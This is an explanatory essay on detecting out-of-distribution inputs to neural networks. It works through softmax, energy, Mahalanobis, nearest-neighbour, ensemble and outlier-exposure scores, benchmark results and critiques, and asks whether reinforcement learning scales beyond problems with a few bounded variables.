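# Detecting novel inputs to neural networks, and whether reinforcement learning needs few variables with known bounds

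## What it means for an input to be unfamiliar, and the claims in dispute

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often millions or billions of them. Training adjusts those numbers until the function gives the right outputs for a collection of examples, such as "dog" for a photograph of a dog. People then use the network on new inputs, some of which look little like anything in the training data. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source than the training data, and call the attempt to recognise such inputs OOD detection. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the term to 2017 and find four neighbouring fields with much the same aim, the best known of which is anomaly detection.

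In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trial and error. Some people doubt that this can work outside problems with few variables and known bounds. Both this dispute and the detection of unfamiliar inputs matter when a program has to act in a situation its training did not cover and nobody knows how much harm a mistake might do.

### Why a network always gives an answer

An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values, runs it through layers of simple arithmetic, and produces one raw score for each class in its training data. The numbers it computes along the way are called features. A last step, the softmax, raises *e* to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the sum of them all. The final values are positive and add up to one, so engineers read them as probabilities. RBC Borealis' tutorial *Out-of-distribution II* explains that the classifier cannot reject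 all the known classes at once, because lowering the probability of one raises the total for the others.

Techapanurak and Okatani (2021), in *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification*, imagine a phone app that recognises dog breeds. If someone points the phone at a sofa, the app may well return "Bull Terrier" with high confidence. This can happen because the softmax depends only on the gaps between raw scores. With three breeds, raw scores of 6, 1 and 0 give 99% for the first breed, and so do raw scores of −94, −99 and −100. An image with very low scores for every breed can therefore get the same confidence as an image with a high score for one.

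None of this matters as long as the app only sees dogs. Most training procedures assume that inputs in use will come from the same source as the training inputs. Yang and colleagues call this the closed-world assumption. A designer can add a "none of these" class, but the network then needs examples of it, and no collection of examples covers everything that is not a dog. RBC Borealis reports that classifiers built directly on such examples work poorly for this reason. A language model can produce the words "I don't know", but the network computes them in the same way as any other output.

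### Two kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between training and use, either in the inputs or in how inputs relate to outputs. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) say there is no shift when the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and right answers Y is unchanged, which means that every pairing of input and answer occurs as often in use as it did in training. They then distinguish two kinds of shift.

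Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. Inputs look different or appear in different proportions, but the right answer for each stays the same. In Tamang and colleagues' image example, the training photographs show dogs sitting in front of grass, and the new photograph shows a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, but the correct label is still "dog". Similarly, a program that learned to sort newspaper film reviews into positive and negative might be given reviews full of slang and typing errors, but a review that praises the film is still positive.

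Semantic shift is a change in what inputs are or mean. For example, a classifier that learned only "dog" and "cat" might receive a photograph of a fox, which looks rather like a dog but belongs to neither class. Similarly, a program that sorts customer emails into billing and delivery questions might receive a threat to sue.

The surveys formalise semantic shift differently. Yang and colleagues describe it as a change in the classes themselves, which also changes P(X). Tamang and colleagues define it as a change in P(Y | X) and allow for cases in which P(X) stays the same. Their broader definition covers cases such as a company deciding that newsletters now count as spam. The right answers change although no email looks any different, so a detector that examines only the emails cannot detect the shift.

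*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two kinds of shift as separate axes, so an input can shift along either or both. A driving system may encounter a bicycle when it has no category for bicycles. It may also encounter only familiar categories, but at night, when its accuracy is likely to drop.

An input can be unfamiliar relative to the system's specification, its training data, or what the network learned. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign recognition network for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the conditions its engineers designed for. A rare European sign lies inside them, but the training set may contain too few pictures of it. The network can also fail to learn another sign because of the training settings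 the engineers chose. It may fail on all three signs, although only the Chinese one is outside the specification.

Large pretrained models have given "novel" an even looser meaning. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) covers detectors that use CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP has learned from so many images that "unlike the training data" no longer describes what people want to detect. Here, an image is novel if it belongs to none of the classes the user has named. The same picture of a fox can therefore be novel for one user and familiar for another, even though the model's weights are the same.

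### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Nearly every detector computes a novelty score for each input, a number meant to be higher the less familiar the input is. A simple choice is one minus the highest softmax probability. Someone picks a threshold, and the detector flags every input that scores above it. With a lower threshold, the detector catches more novel inputs but also flags more familiar ones. The share of familiar inputs that the detector flags is the false alarm rate.

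Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. If two novel inputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three familiar ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the novel input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Many papers, including *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), multiply these values by 100.

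Papers use another common figure, FPR95, for opposite errors. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses it for the share of novel inputs that are accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) uses it for the share of familiar inputs that are flagged when the threshold catches 95% of shifted ones. Only the second is a false alarm rate. Lower is better in both cases, so the difference is easy to miss.

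None of these figures depends on how rare novel inputs are, but in practice rarity strongly affects what share of alarms are correct. Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are novel, and its detector catches 95% of novel inputs with a false alarm rate of 5%. The detector raises 95 true alarms and 4,995 false ones (5% of the 99,900 familiar inputs), so under 2% of its 5,090 alarms are correct.

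The same detector looks very different when novel inputs are common:

| Novel inputs per 100,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 100 | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

Experiments often fall near the top of that table. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning*, for instance, uses an unlabelled ImageNet pool of 7,000 familiar images and 7,000 shifted ones.

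The hypothetical detector is already fairly accurate. If the scores of familiar and novel inputs follow bell curves of equal width, catching 95% of novel inputs at a 5% false alarm rate corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.99. When Techapanurak and Okatani held back five dog breeds and tested whether detectors could pick them out, the best method reached an AUROC of 0.94 with a pretrained network and 0.69 with a network trained from scratch. In the example with 100 novel inputs, a detector that still caught 95 of them would need a false alarm rate just below 0.1% for even half its alarms to be correct.

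How much these false alarms matter depends on what each alarm triggers. About one in 54 flagged inputs is novel, compared with one in 1,000 overall, so a quick second check of the flagged inputs could be useful. If every alarm returns control to a driver, people probably won't tolerate 4,995 needless handovers.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

The networks discussed so far only label inputs, but in reinforcement learning a network chooses actions. Murphy (2025) describes the basic loop in *Reinforcement Learning*. An agent is in a state, such as the temperature of a room and the time of day. It picks an action, such as turning the heating on, using a rule called its policy, which is now usually a neural network. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that might combine comfort with the cost of fuel. Nobody tells the agent which action was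 correct. It has to find a policy that maximizes the total expected reward, and its actions affect which states it meets next.

The horizon is the number of steps over which an agent's actions have consequences that it must learn about. Some tasks have a fixed length. For others, designers multiply each later reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the quantity to maximise becomes

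r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 15 steps from now counts for 0.86, and the agent in effect plans over about 100 steps. If no reward exceeds 1 in magnitude, the discounted sum cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here. Murphy notes that discounting keeps an endless sum finite provided that the rewards are bounded.

### The three claims

With these terms in place, the claims in dispute are as follows.

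- Few methods exist for judging whether an input is novel to a neural network.
- Such methods would help to predict what the network will do under distribution shift.
- Reinforcement learning scales only to problems with a few variables whose bounds people know in advance.

Taken literally, the claim that there are few detection methods is false. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 of them, and Yang and colleagues surveyed five fields to organize the literature. A better version of the complaint appears in the forum discussion under the post *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution*, where a commenter suggested six papers on detection. The poster replied that four of them require a dataset of familiar inputs, and that the other two only restate that classifiers are less confident on strange inputs. The poster wanted a method that needs only the trained model.

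The claim worth arguing about is that few methods work with no labelled classes, no training set and no examples of the novel inputs to come. Each of these can be missing in practice. Many networks are not classifiers, and people who download a model often get its weights without its data. Examples of future novel inputs are the oddest requirement, since a detector is meant to catch what nobody foresaw, and Techapanurak and Okatani cite evidence that methods tuned on one kind of novel input do poorly on another. Dropping a single requirement is not so hard. RBC Borealis describes methods that need a clean training set but no labels, and the CLIP detectors in Miyai and colleagues' survey can work without training images as long as the user names the classes. Dropping all three at once is a much narrower problem. *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning* addresses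 it directly, examining whether someone with full access to a network's weights but no data can tell familiar inputs from novel ones.

The claim about prediction has a modest reading and an ambitious one. Martin and Elster (2020), in *Detecting unusual input to neural networks*, hold the modest one, that an unusual input is a sign that unexpected behaviour may follow. This would require errors to be more common among high-scoring inputs than among low-scoring ones. On the ambitious reading, the score helps predict which behaviour will follow, such as whether a car will brake or swerve. Evidence for the modest reading does not necessarily support the ambitious one. Even the modest reading needs empirical testing, because a network may correctly label an unfamiliar input, such as the dog in the raincoat, and misread a traffic sign that its training set contained.

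The claim about reinforcement learning combines two conditions, a small number of variables and known bounds on them, and one could be necessary even if the other is not. A lookup table shows why someone might believe both are needed. If an agent tracks six quantities, each divided into 20 levels, and has 5 possible actions, a table with one entry per combination needs 20⁶ × 5 = 320 million entries. A seventh quantity raises that to 6.4 billion. Dividing a quantity into 20 levels also requires first deciding its lower and upper bounds. *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* (2025) confirms that the number of states often grows exponentially with the number of components in a system, but adds that many real environments have structure that a learner can exploit. For example, when several states behave alike, the agent can apply what it learns about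 one to the others.

"Bounds" is also ambiguous. The claim is about the ranges of the variables, such as how hot the room can get, whereas Murphy's condition is about rewards, and so about how much the agent can lose in a single step. An agent may know the range of every instrument reading without knowing how much damage one wrong action could do.

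## The case that a trained network already reveals what is unfamiliar to it

A network has to return an answer for every input, but it first computes hundreds or thousands of features and a raw score for each class. People who build detectors argue that these numbers usually differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so a short extra calculation can tell the two apart, often without changing the network. If they are right, the designer of the dog-breed app could detect that the sofa is unfamiliar by using numbers the app already computes.

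### Early proposals: a road vehicle and an oil pipeline

*Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (Pomerleau, 1992) describes a network that steered a test vehicle from camera images of 30 by 32 pixels. The network passed those 960 values through a much smaller layer of hidden units. Pomerleau trained it to use those units to produce a steering direction and, at the same time, to reproduce the input image on a second set of 960 outputs. So few units cannot encode every detail of an arbitrary image. Training fits them to whatever recurs in the training images, such as the position of the road edges, so the network makes a poor copy of a road that looks different.

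To compare the input image I with its reconstruction R, Pomerleau used their correlation:

ρ(I, R) = (mean(I × R) − mean(I) × mean(R)) / (σ_I σ_R)

I × R is the pixel-by-pixel product of the images, and σ_I and σ_R are the standard deviations of their pixel values. The novelty score is 1 − ρ. Differences in overall brightness and contrast, which can arise even when the road is familiar, don't affect the correlation.

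Training took about three minutes, while a person drove a quarter to half a mile and a camera recorded several hundred images. Pomerleau then tested the network on a quarter-mile stretch that began as a single lane and became a two-lane street. Along this stretch, 1 − ρ had a correlation of 0.92 with the steering error, the difference between the network's steering and a person's. The system slowed the vehicle when the reconstruction was poor. It also ran several networks side by side, each trained on one type of road, and gave control to the one with the best reconstruction. In this way the vehicle drove itself on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour.

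The 0.92 correlation comes from one short drive that included a fork and a change of road width. Two curves that both jump at those places will correlate strongly almost regardless of what they do elsewhere. Pomerleau attributed the method's success to the network's few hidden units and the narrow range of training situations. A network large enough to copy any image would have a low reconstruction error even on unfamiliar images. He had not yet tried the method outside driving.

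Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, left the network alone and measured the inputs. The application was monitoring the flow in oil pipelines, where operators were reluctant to rely on a network that might meet unusual readings in routine use. Bishop's approach was to fit a probability density to the training inputs, which is a function p(x) that is high where training inputs are common and low where they are rare. The novelty score is then −log p(x). In the same year, Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, built the density as a weighted sum of bell curves,

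p(x) = Σ_j w_j N(x; μ_j, Σ_j),

where each bell curve N has a centre μ_j, a spread Σ_j and a weight w_j. They fitted it to "normal" states only and used it to find epileptic seizures in a medical recording, so the method needed no examples of seizures to learn from.

Estimating a density is practical when the input is a few instrument readings, but less so when it is a photograph. A small colour photograph has 150,000 pixel values, and two photographs of the same dog can differ in nearly all of them. Most later detectors therefore use numbers the network has already computed from the image, such as its features or outputs.

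### Scores from the output layer

The standard starting point is the simple softmax score from the previous section. With z₁, …, z_K for the raw scores, which researchers call logits, it is

novelty = 1 − max_k p_k, where p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Using a classifier's top probability to detect novel inputs requires no training data and no examples of novel inputs. It can work even when the classifier is overconfident, because a detector needs only the ranking of the probabilities. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits and found an average top probability of 91%, far too high for images that contain no digit. Real digits usually got a higher probability still, so the score separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. A classifier trained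 on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, reached 0.95 against photographs of scenes. These results are old, but the score is still a baseline that detectors have to beat.

The energy score also uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax ignores:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Higher energy means a more novel input. For example, two inputs might have logits (6, 1, 0) and (2, −3, −4). The second set is the first with 4 subtracted from every entry, so softmax gives both inputs the same probabilities, with a top value of 0.991, and cannot separate them. For the first input, the exponentials of the logits add up to 403.43 + 2.72 + 1 = 407.15, and the logarithm of that is 6.01. For the second, they add up to 7.39 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 7.46, with a logarithm of 2.01. The energies are the negatives of these logarithms, −6.01 and −2.01, so the energy score ranks the second input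 as more novel.

The log-sum-exp equals the largest logit minus the logarithm of the top probability. When the classifier is confident, the second term is tiny (0.009 in this example), so energy is almost the same as the largest logit with its sign reversed. The largest logit is itself a popular score. According to an abstract quoted in the thread under *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution*, it beat earlier methods on all the large-scale tasks tested.

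Each logit is a weighted sum of features plus a constant, and training makes the features respond strongly to the patterns that distinguish the classes. An unfamiliar input without those patterns tends to produce weak features, which leave its logits low and close to the constants. This is not guaranteed, because training optimizes for correct labels on familiar inputs and does not constrain the logits of any others.

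### Distances between features

The Mahalanobis score moves one step back, to the features φ(x) in the layer just before the logits. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, set out the calculation. First, run the labelled training set through the network and average the features of each class c to get a centre μ_c. Next, compute a covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how much each feature varies around its class centre and which features vary together. The novelty score of a new input is its distance from the closest centre:

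novelty = min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by how much familiar inputs vary along it. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input that lies 2 from the closest centre along the first feature scores 2²/2² = 1, which is unremarkable. An input that lies 2 away along the second scores 2²/0.5² = 16, even though its Euclidean distance from the centre is the same. This method is close to Bishop's, but it fits one bell curve per class and uses features in place of raw inputs.

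Classes do not always form neat bell-shaped clouds, however. "Dog" might consist of one cluster of portraits and another of dogs running on beaches, and the centre would then lie between them, where there are few dogs. Nearest-neighbour scores avoid the problem. Someone stores the features of the training examples, usually scaled to length 1, and measures how far a new input's features z(x) are from the k-th closest stored example:

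novelty = ‖z(x) − z₍ₖ₎‖

This requires training examples but no class labels. With k = 1, a single odd training image can make similar images look familiar. A large k avoids that but makes genuine members of small groups look less familiar. Krumpl and colleagues searched values of k from 1 to 1,000. The method also needs about 10 gigabytes of memory to store the features for a network with 2,048 features and ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

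### Several networks, or stand-in outliers

Another approach is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights. The training data pushes them towards the same outputs on familiar inputs, but nothing pushes them together elsewhere, so disagreement is a sign of novelty. For M classifiers with outputs p⁽¹⁾, …, p⁽ᴹ⁾ and average output p̄, a common measure is

disagreement = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p⁽ᵐ⁾), where H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k.

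H is the entropy, which is zero when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. Suppose one network gives "cat" 99% and "dog" 1%, and another gives the reverse. Their average is 50–50, which has an entropy of 0.69, while each network's own entropy is only 0.06. The disagreement is the difference, 0.64. If both networks had answered 50–50, the disagreement would be zero. This is useful because a blurred photograph of a familiar animal can leave every network undecided without being novel. For networks that output a number, such as a steering angle, the variance of their outputs measures the disagreement instead. However, five networks take roughly five times as much computation to train and run as one, and networks trained on the same data can make the same mistakes.

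Outlier exposure instead changes how the classifier learns. Its proposers' abstract, which the poster of *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution* quotes, describes training detectors "against an auxiliary dataset of outliers" so that they also detect anomalies of kinds they have not met. In the usual version for classifiers, the training loss has two parts:

loss = average over familiar x of −log p_y(x) + λ × average over outliers x′ of −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′)

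The first part rewards a high probability for the right class y. The second rewards equal probabilities across the classes for outliers, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. With ten classes, the penalty for an outlier is 2.30 if every class gets 10%, and 4.15 if one class gets 91% and the others get 1% each. After training, the ordinary softmax score is the detector.

The weak point is the choice of outliers, because later novel inputs may look nothing like them. A related experiment by Krumpl and colleagues suggests that this matters a good deal. They examined a detector that combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers and uses real outliers to set each layer's weight. The best weights changed with the outliers, with early layers counting most for some medical images and late layers for ImageNet. The detector averaged an AUROC of 0.98 across three medical tasks but 0.54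 on ImageNet, which is barely better than guessing.

The methods differ a great deal in what they require:

| Method | What raises the novelty score | What it needs besides the network |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | A poor copy of the input | Training inputs and an extra trained output |
| Input density | Few training inputs nearby | Training inputs |
| Softmax | A low top probability | Nothing, if the network is a classifier |
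| Energy | Low logits overall | Nothing, if the network is a classifier |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features far from every class centre | Training inputs with class labels |
| Nearest neighbours | Features far from stored examples | Training inputs |
| Ensemble | Disagreement between networks | Several networks trained on the same data |
| Outlier exposure | A low top probability after extra training | Labelled training inputs, outliers and further training |

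### A proposal that uses the weights alone

No row in that table helps someone who has downloaded a network that is not a classifier, without its training data. The post *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution* offers a method for this case. Run the input x through the network and record a set of features f(x) from somewhere in the middle. Nudge the input slightly, by δ, and record the features again. Then compute the cosine similarity between the two:

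s(x) = f(x) · f(x + δ) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(x + δ)‖)

The similarity is 1 if the features keep the same direction and falls as their direction changes. Under the proposal, an input counts as unfamiliar if its features barely move and familiar if they move a lot. The poster took the features from the third-last convolutional stage of an image network and said almost any other part would work. The method needs only two runs of the network, so it takes very little compute.

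The poster's explanation concerns the information a network discards. Many networks use a step called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. If a nudge changes a unit's value from −3 to −2.9 before this step, the output is still zero and the change is lost. A change from 0.5 to 0.6 is passed on. According to the poster, training gives more room in the network's features to differences that matter for its task and squeezes the rest together. Unfamiliar inputs would tend to land in the regions the poster calls "pinched", where a nudge makes little difference.

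The evidence was a similarity value for each of four pictures, some of them photographs with scribbles added, and one commenter was unimpressed. The poster answered that the training set contained camera images but no scribbled-on ones, and that published work also tests on corrupted images. That is a reasonable reply, but a scribble on a photograph of a truck is a covariate shift, because the input changes while the correct label is still "truck". Success on these pictures would therefore not show that the method can detect a new class of object. The poster also mentions that another user reproduced the effect in language models, but the thread contains no AUROC for either result.

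The same commenter raised a more serious problem. A network may respond strongly to nudges in some familiar regions and weakly in others, which would make the score unreliable. For example, the response might be strong for a photograph of a dog that looks halfway between two breeds and very weak for a textbook portrait of one breed, though both are familiar. The "pinching" explanation describes an average difference between familiar and unfamiliar regions, and does not rule out large differences within each.

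The average might even have the opposite relationship to familiarity. Engineers often train image classifiers to give the same answer for slightly altered copies of a training photograph, which should make features near familiar inputs more stable. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) builds a detector on this tendency. It estimates how smoothly each layer transforms the previous layer's features, and treats inputs with smoother transformations as more familiar. This method also needs only the weights and architecture. The two methods measure different things, so both could work, perhaps on different networks. But if the direction depends on the network, someone with no familiar examples cannot tell whether a high or low score indicates a novel input.

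Other commenters suggested established alternatives. One linked a method that estimates how much the network's weights would have to change to represent an input properly. The poster objected that it requires labels and the training loss, and applies only to the model as a whole. Another proposed training a separate network to reconstruct inputs and measuring what it fails to reproduce. This is close to Pomerleau's method and needs the training set. The poster is right that neither fits the problem as stated. Measuring the AUROC for several networks on a hundred familiar and a hundred unfamiliar inputs would provide more evidence about the proposal than the rest of the thread does.

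### How well the scores do on images

Image benchmarks provide that kind of evidence for the other methods. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) standardised the comparisons, and much later work uses its image collections, which distinguish near from far novelty. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) defines near novelty as unseen classes that resemble the familiar ones, and far novelty as a large difference in content or domain, such as pictures of digits for a network trained on photographs of objects.

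The broadest recent comparison is the September 2026 study by Krumpl and colleagues, who tested 22 existing detectors and one of their own, PRISM, on natural, medical and industrial images. PRISM joins features from early and late layers into one long vector and finds the 512 directions along which the training vectors vary most. It then multiplies the Mahalanobis distance within those directions by the squared length of the part of the vector they cannot reproduce. This squared length is in effect Pomerleau's reconstruction error, computed on features. PRISM uses labelled training data but no outliers. It added less than 1% to the running time when the network processed 16 or more images at once.

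These are their results for a network trained on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the share of near-novel images that go undetected when the false alarm rate is 5%.

| Score | AUROC, near (CIFAR-100: other classes of object) | AUROC, far (SVHN: house numbers) | AUROC, extreme (industrial images) | Near-novel images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 61% |
| Energy | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 51% |
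| Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 70% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 51% |
| PRISM | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 54% |

PRISM separates the industrial images perfectly using features from a network that never trained on anything like them, which strongly supports the detector builders. The softmax and energy scores do worse on those images than on unseen classes of ordinary objects, so a bigger difference is not always easier to detect. For near novelty, even the best scores in the table miss about half of the novel images at a 5% false alarm rate, despite an AUROC of almost 0.9.

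Larger photographs with more classes are harder still. On SSB-Hard, a collection of classes chosen for their similarity to ImageNet's, PRISM's AUROC is 0.69. A variant of the Mahalanobis score, which subtracts the distance to the centre of all the training data, reaches 0.75 but still misses 71% of the novel images at a 5% false alarm rate. In the earlier example of 100 novel inputs among 100,000, it would catch 29 and raise the same 4,995 false alarms. Some of the errors come from the test material. Krumpl and colleagues found that in many of the failures on natural images, the familiar and novel classes overlapped or the novel object was a small part of an otherwise ordinary scene.

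The medical results support the idea that a network's features can contain evidence of novelty that is lost in its outputs. On endoscopic video of surgery, the softmax score had an AUROC of 0.40, which is worse than guessing, because novel images tended to get higher confidence than familiar ones. The Mahalanobis score on last-layer features reached 0.74, and PRISM, which includes earlier layers, reached 0.93. A plausible reason is that late layers keep mainly the information that separates the trained classes, while early layers still retain differences in colour or texture caused by a different camera or procedure.

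Energy can also fail. Averaged over near, far and extreme novelty on ImageNet, its AUROC was 0.42, against 0.78 for plain softmax and 0.90 for the Mahalanobis score. Energy therefore loses the advantage it had in the worked example if the level of the logits no longer tracks familiarity. The training method is probably the cause. Krumpl and colleagues used a version of the network trained with a newer recipe for higher accuracy, and *One Model, Many Behaviors* found that such recipes squeeze the largest logits of different inputs into a narrower range, which increases the overlap between familiar and novel inputs.

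*One Model, Many Behaviors* isolates this effect by testing its 21 detectors on 56 versions of a single network design, all trained on ImageNet in different ways. The kind of novelty accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of detector and training recipe for another 21%, more than either the detector or the recipe alone. Detection improved with the network's accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original recipe, and then got slightly worse on average. SCALE, which rescales features before computing the energy, had the best average rank, but its results varied widely with the recipe. Scores based on distances or on statistics of the features were steadier. In the 2026 comparison, SCALE scored only 0.69 on ImageNet.

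They are not always better, though. In figures that *RankOOD* (2025) lists for another classifier, the softmax score missed 55% of near-novel images when the threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones, and the Mahalanobis score missed 79%. Published rankings may not hold for a particular network, so someone choosing a detector has to find some novel inputs and test the candidates on that network.

Large pretrained networks can reduce the dependence on one classifier's training. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, which matches images with text, to compare each image with the names of the familiar classes and with other, "negative" texts. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the method's AUROC is 1.00 against handwritten digits and 0.92 against CIFAR-100, slightly above the table's best score of 0.90. With ImageNet as the familiar data, it is 0.97 on photographs of textures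 but 0.84 on NINCO, a collection of objects close to ImageNet's classes but outside them.

*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) drops the class names as well. It uses features from DINO networks, which learn from images without labels, and leaves the networks' weights unchanged. It compares a single overall Mahalanobis distance with a more elaborate detector that examines the local neighbourhood of each input. Both do well on small benchmarks, and the gap between them shrinks as the pretrained networks get larger, which supports the view that good features matter more than an elaborate score. Datasets such as SSB-Hard and NINCO remain difficult, and the method still needs a set of familiar images to compute the centre and covariance.

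## The case that detectors answer a different question

At a false alarm rate of 5%, even the best scores in the CIFAR-10 comparison missed about half of the near-novel images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that no formula applied to an ordinary classifier will be enough to solve this problem, because the classifier's outputs and features measure something other than novelty.

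They divide the usual scores into two families. Scores computed from the logits, such as softmax and energy, measure how unsure the network is about which known label fits. Scores computed from features, such as the Mahalanobis distance, measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. Neither measurement shows whether the input came from a different source, which is what a user wants to know. A photograph of a desk with a mug, a lamp and a keyboard has several correct labels, so a classifier may spread its probability among them even when the training set contains many such pictures. An animal from outside the training classes may get a confident label and have features similar to those of the training images.

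### Features that training never needed

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks. It labelled 95% of test images correctly. They then gave it pictures of dogs and scored them with the Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats.

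To separate cats from airplanes and trucks, a network needs to respond to something like fur or ears, and dogs have both. Training changes the features only where this reduces labelling errors, and telling cats from dogs would not reduce any in this training set. If two images produce the same last-layer features φ(x), every score computed from φ(x) is the same for both, including the logits. In a similar test, a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with the same range of confidence as for real trucks.

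Because a test with only three classes is open to criticism, Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. To measure how much evidence of novelty the networks' features retain, they trained a linear classifier on the features of labelled familiar and novel images. Even with these labelled examples of both kinds, which no real detector has, this "oracle" could not cleanly separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from classes that do not overlap with ImageNet's. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible.

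"Irreducible" is a little strong, because the oracle draws a flat boundary through the last layer of features, and a curved boundary might do better. Adding earlier layers might also help, as it did for Krumpl and colleagues' surgical videos. But earlier layers help only if they retain the relevant difference, and their training didn't reward that either.

Some of the error also arises because the Mahalanobis distance adds up all of a network's feature directions, when only a few may separate familiar from novel inputs. When Li and colleagues used the novel images to choose which directions to keep, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions depended on the novel images. With one of the networks, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made it harder to detect photographs of textures and iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals. A designer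 who does not know what kind of novelty to expect therefore cannot know which directions to keep.

### When uncertainty and novelty come apart

Familiar images can produce high uncertainty. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from more than one class, and Li and colleagues used human annotations to find them. When they compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, scores based on logits separated the familiar images from the novel ones poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

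Novel images can also produce low uncertainty. Networks often gave confident labels to pictures of striped surfaces, which belong to no ImageNet class, and all the logit scores performed close to chance on them. Across 14 networks and three collections of novel images, the softmax score missed an average of 66.5% of the novel images at a 5% false alarm rate. The other logit scores missed more than 60%.

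The problem also appears in text. The test used a version of the language model BART that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It was 96% accurate on familiar sentence pairs. At a 5% false alarm rate, the scores missed 95% to 96% of pairs written about image captions, which is no better than flagging 5% of inputs at random. They missed 83% to 88% of pairs adapted from a question-answering dataset.

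The caption result is weaker evidence than it looks. Those pairs pose the same task with the same three answers, so they are a covariate shift, and the model may well answer them correctly. A user who wants good answers has no reason to object if BART stays confident on them. Li and colleagues make a related point about image networks, which engineers design to give the same output when an object moves within the picture. The better a network handles harmless changes, the harder they are to detect from its output.

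### Confidence can grow with distance

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common kind of network becomes more confident as inputs get further from the training data. The theorem covers networks whose only nonlinear steps are ReLU and a few similar operations.

Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Inside one region, each logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant:

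z_k(x) = v_k · x + a_k

Now multiply an input x by a growing number α. The point αx moves outward in a straight line, and since there are finitely many regions, it eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on,

z_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k.

If one class has the largest v_k · x, its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α, and its softmax probability approaches 1. The theorem holds for almost every starting input x if no two classes have identical weights v_k within a region, a condition Hein and colleagues consider very mild.

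For example, suppose there are two classes, with v_k · x equal to 0.3 and 0.1 and both constants zero, so the gap between the logits is 0.2α. The network's confidence is 55% at α = 1, 88% at α = 10, and 99.995% at α = 50. Dividing all the logits by a fixed number is a common way to correct overconfidence, but the confidence still approaches 100% as α grows, only more slowly.

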